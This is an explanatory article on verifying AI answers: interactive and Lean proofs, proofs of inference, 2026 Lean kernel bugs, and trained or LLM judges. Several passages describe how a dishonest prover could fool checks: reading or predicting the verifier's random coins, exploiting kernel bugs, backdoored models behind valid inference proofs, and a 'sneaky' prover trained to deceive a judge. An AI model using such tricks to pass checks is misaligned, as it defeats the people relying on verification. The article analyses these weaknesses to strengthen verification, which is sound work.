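Other questions have several fully correct answers. Soundness then guarantees that the model's answer is one of them, but it doesn't limit how the model chooses among them. The Diffie–Hellman method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear, uses large primes like those in the cryptographic example. Suppose a user asks a model for a 600-digit prime for this purpose, with the factors of p − 1 as proof. A huge number of primes fit the request, and a dishonest maker could train the model to choose only those for which p − 1 has no large factors, as with 43. The proof would be valid and p would be prime, but keys based on p would be easy to break. A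 method that Stephen Pohlig and Martin Hellman published in 1978 does this by splitting the problem into a small one for each factor.

Here the verifier could require that p − 1 has at least one very large prime factor. This takes one more comparison, since the proof already lists the factors. But whoever writes the verifier has to know about the attack to think of the condition. A user who asks only for "a prime" and gets a proof that the number is prime is not protected from the attack.

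### Proving which model gave the answer

Companies can also offer cryptographic proofs of inference, which users may mistake for proofs of correctness. These proofs show only that a particular model produced a particular output. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer y to a question x, it sends a proof that running the committed model on x gives y. In the zero-knowledge versions, the user can check the proof without learning the weights.

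The proof shows that y is the model's answer, not that y is right. The two kinds of proof compare as follows for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159.

| What happened | Can the company prove that the agreed model produced the answer? | Can anyone prove that the answer is correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed model answered 53 | yes | yes |
| The agreed model answered 51 | yes | no |
| A cheaper model answered 53 | no, unless the agreed model gives 53 too | yes |
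| A cheaper model answered 51 | no, unless the agreed model gives 51 too | no |

A proof of inference is still useful when no formal rule for the right answer exists. A bank can use one to show that it judged every loan application with the same model. A customer can use one to check that the model answering is the one that scored well in a published test, but that score is an average and doesn't show that any particular answer is right. A proof of inference also doesn't reveal a backdoor. If the committed model has a hidden rule that approves doctored loan applications, the bank can still give a valid proof that the model approved one.

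If the model chooses its words at random, the proof has to cover the random numbers as well. Otherwise, the company could run the model many times and prove only the output it prefers.

The two guarantees coincide when the user's question is about a program. If the question is "what does this payroll program return for these hours?", then a proof that the program returned y also proves that y is the right answer. But an employee who wants to know whether the pay is correct is asking a different question, whose answer depends on whether the program follows the contract.

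### What a Lean check settles

A Lean proof has a formal statement and a list of steps. Lean checks that the statement follows from its axioms and definitions, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. The author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Lean reports the gap. If the proof passes with no gaps, the formal statement is a theorem, apart from possible faults in Lean itself.

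A reader still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language. This is much less work than checking the proof, since a proof of hundreds of pages may have a statement of a few lines. But the reader also has to look up the definitions that the statement uses, and small details can change its meaning.

Suppose a user asks for a proof that a company's income minus its spending never falls below zero. The person who formalises this claim declares income and spending as natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 upwards. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "income − spending is at least 0" is then true for every company, even one that spends more than it earns, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. With integers, 3 − 5 equals −2, and Lean would accept no proof of the claim.

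A statement can also be true because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, every whole number above 10 and below 5 is prime, since there are no such numbers. A research theorem may have a dozen assumptions, and a contradiction between two of them may be harder to notice. One safeguard is to also ask for a proof that at least one object meets all the assumptions.

Errors in the formal statement can easily outweigh the soundness error. Suppose that one formal statement in 1,000 differs from the user's question in a way that makes an accepted answer wrong. Lowering s from 2^−20 to 2^−40 cuts the chance of a false acceptance from about one in a million to one in a trillion, but the user's total risk stays at about one in 1,000.

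### OpenAI's mathematics releases

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with a Lean proof for each. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. OpenAI accepts responsibility for their correctness. The manuscripts fill 249 pages. The formalisation files record one week of running time, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs contain no "sorry".

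One of the ten results concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n grid of numbers in a similar way to the determinant. OpenAI claims that any arithmetic formula for it must have size at least on the order of n⁴/log n. A reader who wants to rely on the Lean proof has to find this bound in the formal statement and check that it applies to all such formulas. If the formal statement had n³ instead, or covered only a restricted type of formula, Lean would still accept a valid proof of it.

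A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's first announcement didn't seem to acknowledge. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The question of credit doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

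#### The Navier–Stokes paper

On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

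A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

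If Hansen is right, a user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true loses little, because the Lean proof supports it. But someone trying to understand the paper can't assume that Lean has checked the paper's argument, and an error there could go unnoticed. Comparing the formal statement with the claim wouldn't have revealed the mismatch, which is between the two proofs.

#### The 722 manuscripts

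On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 families of related results. The model wrote them during an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

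OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Reports differ on who found the error. OpenAI said an internal audit found it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

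Lean would very probably have caught this error, because an argument that relies on a wrong sign has a step that doesn't follow. But it could miss a wrong sign in the statement itself, as with −53, because it accepts any valid proof of the altered statement.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one outdated citation. Corrections to statements and hypotheses matter to a reader who had already compared a manuscript's claim with something else, because the claim itself may have changed. OpenAI has promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the earlier ones public, so readers can see which claim they relied on. Infobae reports that more corrections followed, some for errors that invalidated a paper's conclusions.

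Mathematicians disagreed about how much the errors matter. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that Lean hasn't checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Fakti reports that Nature called the release unprecedented in scale and found reactions ranging from praise to alarm at the number of unreviewed papers.

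The share of results with Lean proofs also varies by field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a Lean specialist, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. He would have learned little about the papers he cared about from an overall figure of 42%, just as a user learns little about one question from average accuracy.

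The Navier–Stokes mismatch made some people doubt the formalised results too. In *Slopocalypse*, a blog post from the week of the release, the mathematician Peter Woit asked whether readers could trust the hundreds of other Lean proofs. Hansen's finding shows that OpenAI had published at least one formal proof that differed from its paper, but it doesn't show that any of the other proofs or their formal statements are wrong. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in late October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

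#### A proof without a published text

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and published the model's output for two of them. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a property called a mass gap. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI claims to have proved that the theory exists but has said little else. A committee of five physicists has the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, readers can't check the proof or compare the exact statement it proves with the one the prize problem asks for.

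## What must a user who cannot check answers still trust?

If the formal claim matches the question, a user who runs a sound verifier doesn't have to trust the model, its maker, its training data or its benchmark score. When the soundness error s is very small, the user can rely on an accepted answer from an anonymous website as much as on one from a famous laboratory.

The user still relies on four things:

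- The proof that the verifier is sound. The missing sign condition in the rule for greatest common divisors shows that such proofs can have gaps.
- The verifier's code, which may not do what the soundness proof describes.
- The machine that runs the code, including its operating system and any malicious software on it.
- The source of randomness, if the verifier tosses coins.

A user who asks for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 has little to take on trust. The soundness proof takes a few lines, the verifier uses no randomness, and a person can do the verifier's check with a pencil instead of relying on its code and the machine that runs it. Nobody can check a long Lean proof by hand, so the user must still trust the code and the machine in that case.

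Most users can't examine these four things any better than they can check the answer. Bob can't do the algebra, and he probably can't review a soundness proof either. But the verifier is one fixed program used for every question, so experts can examine it before Bob asks anything. Nobody can examine a model's answers to every future question in advance. When an expert finds a mistake in the verifier, correcting it helps every user.

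### Who ran the verifier?

Suppose a website shows the word "verified" next to an answer. A user who didn't run the verifier has no proof that either the answer or the label is true. The company could show the label without running the verifier, or run an old version with a known bug. A soundness error of 2^−40 applies only when the verifier runs properly, so it doesn't limit how often the label is false.

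The simplest remedy is to run the verifier on the user's own device, which is practical because a good verifier needs little computing power. In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) describe a program in which a powerful, untrusted server solves the problem and proves the result, while the verifier runs on the client's computer.

A user who can't run the verifier has to trust somebody else to run it. For example, Lean has a public leaderboard for AI systems that write formal proofs, where the organisers' software checks each submitted solution and publishes the outcome. Readers have to trust the organisers, but not the companies that submit proofs.

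A user can also ask several organisations to run the verifier on the same answer and accept it only if all of them report success. One honest organisation with a working verifier will then reject a wrong answer, except with probability s, but one dishonest organisation can block a right answer. Woodcock and colleagues discuss the same idea for computations in general. They warn that it assumes failures are unrelated, while cloud services often run on the same hardware and software. If all the organisations use the same faulty verifier, they will all accept the same wrong answer.

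Another option in the survey is remote attestation, in which a computer sends a reliable statement about the software it is running. A service could use this to show that it ran the published verifier. The user would then rely on the attestation scheme and the hardware behind it instead of the company's claim.

### Why the verifier's coins must stay hidden

In the graph protocol from Merlin-Bench, the verifier picks one of two graphs at random and renames its points, and the model proves that the graphs differ by saying which one the verifier picked. Suppose the model falsely claims that graph A, with links 1–2 and 2–3, differs from graph B, with links 1–3 and 3–2. Both are paths of three points, so they are the same apart from the names. If the verifier sends a path whose middle point is 1, the path contains no information about which graph the verifier picked, because randomly renaming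 either graph gives this path a third of the time. Any reply is therefore right with probability 1/2, however much computing power the model has.

If the model can see the coin that decided between A and B, it can report the result and pass every round, even if A and B are identical, so adding rounds doesn't help. If it sees the coin in only half the rounds and guesses in the rest, it passes each round with probability 3/4. A false claim then survives 24 rounds about once in 1,000 tries, compared with once in 17 million if the model never sees the coin.

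Shu and colleagues state that the prover's input doesn't include the verifier's random seed, the starting value for generating its random numbers. In their benchmark, the verifier runs on a local server and the models can run code. An agent that found a way to read the server's memory could pass every round of the graph protocol without proving anything.

The model could also work out the coins if the verifier generates them badly. Suppose the verifier's software uses the current time in seconds as its seed, which allows only 86,400 seeds per day. A dishonest prover can run the same software with each seed and see which one produces the renamed graph it received. For graphs with 20 points, usually only one will, and the prover then knows every later coin too.

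Some protocols let the prover see the random numbers, but only after it has sent the message they test. One is the sum-check protocol, which proves that the values of a polynomial add up to a claimed total and is a component of many larger proof systems. Czerner and colleagues work through a small case that amounts to a model giving 2 as the sum of x² at x = 0 and x = 1, when the true total is 1.

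1. The model sends a polynomial of degree at most 2, which is supposed to be x².
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. The honest polynomial x² fails this test, so a dishonest model has to send something else, such as 2x.
3. The verifier picks a random number r and checks that the polynomial has the value r² at r.

Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, as 2x and x² do at 0 and 2. So if the verifier picks r at random from 2^61 − 1 possible numbers, using arithmetic that wraps around, a false total passes with probability at most about one in a quintillion. But a model that knows r in advance can almost always pass. If r is 2, it sends 2x. If r is 3, it sends (x² + 3x)/2, which equals 2x at 0 and 1 but x² at 3.

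### Passing a proof on to someone else

Suppose Alice runs the graph protocol with a model, the verifier accepts, and she sends Bob the transcript together with the coins. Bob can check that every reply matches its coin, but he can't tell whether the exchange ever took place. Alice could have tossed the coins, renamed the graphs and written in the right replies herself, even for two identical graphs, and the result would look just like a genuine transcript. Bob has to run the protocol himself or trust Alice. For the same reason, a company can't prove an answer to its customers by publishing the logs of its own interactive checks.

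A certificate doesn't have this problem. Anyone who receives the numbers 212, 159, 53, 1 and −1 can repeat the verifier's arithmetic years later, no matter who supplied them.

The philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject probabilistic proofs while they accept proofs that are incomplete, very long or partly the work of computers. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replied that acceptable proofs are transferable and probabilistic ones are not. Roughly, a proof is transferable if an expert can be convinced by reading it, without relying on the author's word.

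If the claimed product of two large matrices has a single wrong entry, half of all possible test vectors in Freivalds' test miss the error. A dishonest author can therefore publish 20 random-looking vectors that all pass, and a reader can't tell from the list whether the author drew them at random or selected them.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disputes Easwaran's definition of transferability and argues that randomised arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. The reader of a matrix product can ignore the published vectors and draw new ones without the author's help, because the prover in Freivalds' test sends only the product. The graph protocol is harder to repeat because it needs a prover that is still available to answer questions. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that Easwaran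 found a gap in his own argument, but doesn't think transferability explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

For many protocols, the Fiat–Shamir transform lets the model replace the interaction with one message that anyone can recheck. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a hash, a function with unpredictable-looking output, to everything it has sent so far. *zkComposer* (2026) describes this as standard in systems that prove machine-learning computations. The soundness guarantee then usually assumes that the hash behaves like true randomness, and it covers only provers with limited computing power. A dishonest prover can keep trying messages until the hash gives convenient challenges, so it could pass 20 Freivalds tests after only about a million tries. The hash must also cover the whole claim and every earlier message. Otherwise, as *VRMaaS*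 (2026) explains, the prover can choose the missing part after it has seen the challenge. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published an attack that works even when the hash covers everything. As *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarises it, for every choice of hash they construct a computation for which the converted version of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's 2008 protocol accepts a false claim.

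### Making the checker smaller and writing it twice

Proof assistants such as Lean reduce the amount of code that users have to trust. Lean includes many programs, called tactics, that help people write proofs, and any of them could have bugs. Each tactic has to produce a complete proof in a simple formal language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it.

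Checking a proof with a second kernel, written by a different programmer, reduces the risk further. Chris Bailey wrote one for Lean, called nanoda, in the programming language Rust. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another, written in Lean itself. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Because this kernel is a Lean program, researchers can prove theorems about it, and that work has exposed one soundness bug.

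The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these could interfere with the check. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator processes the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer. It then checks that the proof is for the user's statement and relies only on axioms the user allows. Finally, it passes the proof to Lean's official kernel and, if the user wishes, to a separate checker called nanoda.

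Lean's *Comparator* lists what the user must still assume. The user's own file and everything it imports must be trustworthy, and the user must not have processed the other party's file on that computer before. The sandbox must work, which depends on the operating system and hardware. At least one of the two kernels must be correct.

### Bugs in Lean in 2026

Several bugs in the summer of 2026 tested these defences. On 22 July, Lean released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect comparator.

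Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, anyone who starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, eventually reaches 1. Nobody has proved or disproved this. Lean detected no gaps in Kumar's proof, but the proof was false.

skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces parts of the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The kernel failed to check one component of certain complicated definitions, so a proof could hide something meaningless there. Nanoda did check that component, but it had a different bug, and Kumar's proof hid something that the older nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix for it a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so the proof got past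 both checkers only if the user's copy of nanoda was out of date. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel, because its author had ported that part of the code.

The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the kernel bug on 28 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could let a false proof pass comparator, and urges anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Further fixes followed on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator without an external checker.

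A second kernel still helps, because a false proof had to exploit both kernels at once to get past an up-to-date installation. But if each kernel had one chance in 1,000 of accepting a particular false proof, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a million only if their faults were unrelated. Copied code makes the faults related, and so does a prover who searches for a proof that exploits both. The problem isn't limited to Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

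#### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Other errors come from outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate a function by following its formal definition or by running a faster compiled version. A proof can optionally rely on the compiled result, in which case the user must also trust the compiler.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a mismatch between the definition and the compiled code of a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one character at an extremely distant position, the definition produced an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could use both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines, with the marks in Lean's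 editor that normally show a proof is complete. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days.

A careful reader could have caught this trick, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and the list for this proof included an extra one for trusting compiled code. Comparator would also reject the proof if the user allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

AI tools helped with all three discoveries. Trail of Bits found its bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A verifier's soundness theorem holds for every prover, but a bug in the verifier's code is dangerous mainly if some prover can find it, and capable models are getting good at finding such bugs.

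A Lean proof is a certificate, so its owner can recheck it whenever a bug in the kernel is fixed. Alice can't recheck the transcript of an interactive proof this way, so if her verifier had a bug, she has to run the protocol again.

### Machine-checked soundness proofs

Errors also occur in the mathematics behind verifiers. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) lists several from published proof systems. One paper understated the probability that cheating would succeed. Another system was insecure because its public setup data contained extra information, a flaw that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

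Garvía Bosshard and colleagues used Isabelle to check the soundness proof of the sum-check protocol. For a polynomial with several variables, the verifier replaces one variable with a random number in each round. If there are n variables, the polynomial has total degree d, and the verifier picks each random number from a set of size q, the theorem states that a false total passes with probability at most

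n × d / q.

For the example with x², this gives 1 × 2 / q, as before. With 30 variables that are each 0 or 1, the sum has about a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds. If d is 60 and q is 2^61 − 1, then s is less than one in a quadrillion.

A user can trust the soundness proof if someone has read the theorem and Isabelle's kernel works, even if no expert has followed every step. But the theorem is about the protocol, and the software that carries it out may still have bugs or use predictable random numbers. The work on Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol has the same limit. It proves soundness assuming the random numbers are uniform and independent, but does not establish that the running software produces such numbers.

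### A program that proves each result to its client

The program iSMC, by Czerner and colleagues, illustrates what this kind of assurance requires in practice. It is a model checker, which decides whether every possible run of a system, such as a circuit design, has a required property, for example that every request eventually gets a reply. A system can have far too many possible states for a user to check one by one.

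iSMC first solves the problem and records the operations it performed. Its prover sends this record to the verifier, which doesn't repeat the operations. The verifier instead represents them as polynomials and asks for their values at random points, as in the sum-check example. An honest prover always succeeds.

The researchers tested it on 53 problems from a 2025 competition for hardware model checkers, keeping only those that iSMC finished within 15 minutes. The verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds. On average it was 33.4 times faster than the prover, although on some problems it took almost as long. The soundness error was at most about one in 4 million, and a user can reduce it by using a larger set of random numbers or repeating the protocol.

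The server does much more work. On average, solving a problem and proving the result took twice as long as solving it alone. The solver was also 5.84 times slower on average than NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no proofs. Multiplying these averages suggests that a proved answer takes roughly 12 times as long as an unproved one from NuSMV. Czerner and colleagues attribute the solver's slowness mainly to a missing optimisation, which they don't yet know how to prove interactively.

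iSMC also has to store all its intermediate results, because the verifier starts its questions from the end of the computation. A variant of the protocol starts from the beginning, so the program can discard results as it goes. But the prover then learns the random numbers before it chooses its polynomials. As in the example with x², a prover that remembers them can pass every check with a false claim.

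The variant is sound only if the prover keeps nothing in memory between questions. Czerner and colleagues consider this reasonable when the software may be faulty but isn't malicious, for instance if its code is public and the user can check that it stores nothing. Compared with the group's earlier method, the variant was about twice as fast on average and used about a sixteenth of the memory. Clients who don't trust the server can't know what it remembers, so they need the original order of questions, which uses more memory.

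## Can a person or a trained judge replace the fixed verifier?

Most questions have no formal definition of a correct answer, so no fixed verifier can check the answers. People check these answers themselves or train a second model, called a judge, to do it. A judge can read arguments in ordinary language on almost any subject, but its designers can't derive a soundness error from how it works, as they can for Freivalds' test.

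### What a guarantee can cover

Suppose a company says that its judge accepts wrong answers only 1% of the time. This could mean any of the following:

- Average over problems and arguments: if someone draws a problem and an argument for a wrong answer from a fixed source, the judge accepts with probability at most 1%.
- Average over problems, but any argument: for 99% of the problems from that source, no argument would get a wrong answer past the judge.
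- Every problem and any argument: whatever the problem and the argument, the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1%. This is the soundness that a fixed verifier has.

Suppose a model answers each problem wrongly and supports its answer with one of 100 equally likely arguments, only one of which the judge accepts. A test would show that the judge has an error rate of 1%. If further training teaches the model to pick the argument the judge accepts, the judge will accept all of its wrong answers, although neither the judge nor the problems have changed. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with the missing sign condition in the rule for greatest common divisors.

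A judge that withstands any argument on 99% of problems is safe from that kind of training, but it still fails users whose problems are in the other 1%. A dishonest person who can choose the problem will choose one of those.

### Training a judge against a deceiver

A developer can prepare a judge for misleading arguments by training another model to produce them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game between two learning programs, in which a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly and a prover tries to convince it of a particular answer, right or wrong. The paper found that only some versions of the game lead to reliable proofs when both sides play well. In those versions, the verifier settles on a way of judging before the prover responds, so it has to allow for the most misleading response.

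Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family. Training alternated between two steps:

1. The judge learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions that the provers of all earlier rounds had written.
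2. The prover learned to convince the new judge. In its "helpful" role it earned a reward for right solutions that the judge found convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones.

The judge became harder to fool over the rounds. People with little time to check the solutions became better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same training therefore made honest solutions clearer and produced a model better at deceiving people.

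Kirchner and colleagues call a judge sound if it rejects every wrong solution that any model of the prover's type can write. They prove that ideal play in the game produces a sound judge if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks don't meet that condition, and training may not find the ideal play. In the experiments, they tested the judge against a limited set of attacks, so the results are averages over mathematics problems and the arguments those attacks produced. These results are better evidence than an ordinary test score because some attackers were looking for weaknesses, but they don't cover every argument a model could write.

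The training also reduced accuracy. The prover solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. In that paper, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tried to avoid the loss by splitting the job between a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to find right answers. The translator then rewrites each solution so that the judge can check it, without changing the answer, and loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

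Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as judge. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the split system 56.9%, while a model trained with the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. Part of the ordinary game's lower accuracy may be because it gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof in this experiment. The translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

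### What it costs never to accept a wrong argument

A judge learns from two kinds of mistake. If it rejects a correct argument, the model can try again, but if it accepts a wrong one, the user relies on a false answer. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Verify to Amplify* how many mistakes a learner must make if it has to avoid accepting wrong arguments.

The learner starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers and knows that one of them always agrees with a human expert, but not which one. It repeatedly receives a problem and an argument made of steps, and has to accept the argument or name the first wrong step. The expert then reveals the correct verdict. The problems and arguments can come in any order, even one chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible.

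If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. After each mistake, it removes the candidates that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. The maximum number of mistakes therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It is 10 for 1,024 candidates and 20 for about a million.

A learner that may never accept a wrong argument has to reject whenever any remaining candidate verifier rejects. In the worst case, each candidate rejects exactly one argument, a different one for each candidate. Someone can then show the learner, one at a time, the right arguments that these candidates reject. The learner has to reject each one, and the expert's ruling eliminates only the candidate that rejected it. With 1,024 candidates, the learner rejects 1,023 right arguments before it knows which verifier is correct.

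If this learner may accept one wrong argument, it can accept everything until the expert corrects it. The correction identifies the right candidate, so it makes only one mistake in total. Other lists are less convenient, but even a small allowance helps a great deal. For any list of 1,024 candidates, the bound of Balcan and colleagues gives these figures:

| Wrong arguments the learner may accept | Total mistakes, at most |
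|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

In some subjects, a learner can be strict and still make few mistakes. In a river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to ferry several items in a small boat, and some items can't be left together unattended. If there are 20 possible moves and the learner has to learn which are legal, there are about a million candidate verifiers, one for each set of legal moves. A strict learner accepts only moves it has already learned are legal, so it never accepts an illegal one. Its only mistakes are rejections of legal moves, and it learns a new legal move from each, so it makes at most 20 mistakes.

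These results cover every problem and any argument, but except in the strict case they limit the number of wrong acceptances over the learner's lifetime, not the chance of one on a given question. A user therefore can't tell whether the learner has wrongly accepted their own answer. The results also assume that the right verifier is on the list. If the list contains every possible setting of a neural network judge with 1.5 billion 16-bit parameters, it has 2 to the power of 24 billion entries, so the logarithmic bound allows 24 billion mistakes.

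An earlier study by Balcan and others (2025) covered the average case. If problems and arguments come from a fixed source, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the candidates are. But to be sure of never accepting a wrong argument, it may need a number proportional to the total number of candidates.

In use, the arguments rarely come from a fixed source, because a model may react to the judge's decisions. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that often proposes a particular wrong step after the judge wrongly rejects something. A perfect verifier never makes that mistake, so recordings of its exchanges with the model almost never contain the step. A judge trained on those recordings is unprepared for what follows its own first wrong rejection. If it trains on its own exchanges instead, with the expert correcting it, it encounters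 the step and learns to reject it.

A judge trained this way can also improve a weak model. The judge checks each step and the model tries again after a rejection, as it would with a fixed verifier. The combined system gives either an argument or "I don't know", and the chance of a wrong argument is small for a new problem from the same source. This guarantee holds on average over problems, and it covers only the models that the judge trained with.

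### One language model questioning another

Developers can also skip the training and have one existing model question another. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with a short argument and three to five separate claims. A second model acted as judge and, in each round, could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim. After a challenge, the first model could defend the claim or change its answer. An answer with no verdict after 12 rounds counted as rejected. The researchers treated an answer as reliable only if the judge accepted it and the first model had never changed it.

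They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection on many subjects. The table combines their results with Zhang and colleagues' later breakdown of the same experiments. "Accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

| Questions | Answering model and judge | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Wrong first answers that the judge accepted | Right first answers that the judge accepted |
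|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

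On GPQA, acceptance was clearly informative for the first two pairs, but the difference for the Gemini pair was small enough to be chance. The two papers give different figures for the share of the Sonnet and Haiku pair's accepted answers that were right. Sedoc and colleagues report 84.2%, or 89.9% when the judge had to issue at least one challenge, while the later paper gives 93.5%.

With the same pair on Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong first answers slightly more often than right ones, and 85% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Zhang and colleagues offer lack of knowledge only as one possible explanation, because nobody recorded what the judge checked. The stronger pair did much better, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong. In mathematics, 77% of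 its accepted answers were right, compared with 28% of the rest, but in engineering, which had only 25 questions, accepted answers were right less often than the rest.

Sedoc and colleagues argue that the protocol can reveal when it isn't trustworthy, because accepted answers are then no more accurate than the others. But checking this requires questions with known answers, so a user with one hard question and a confident acceptance from Haiku would have no warning.

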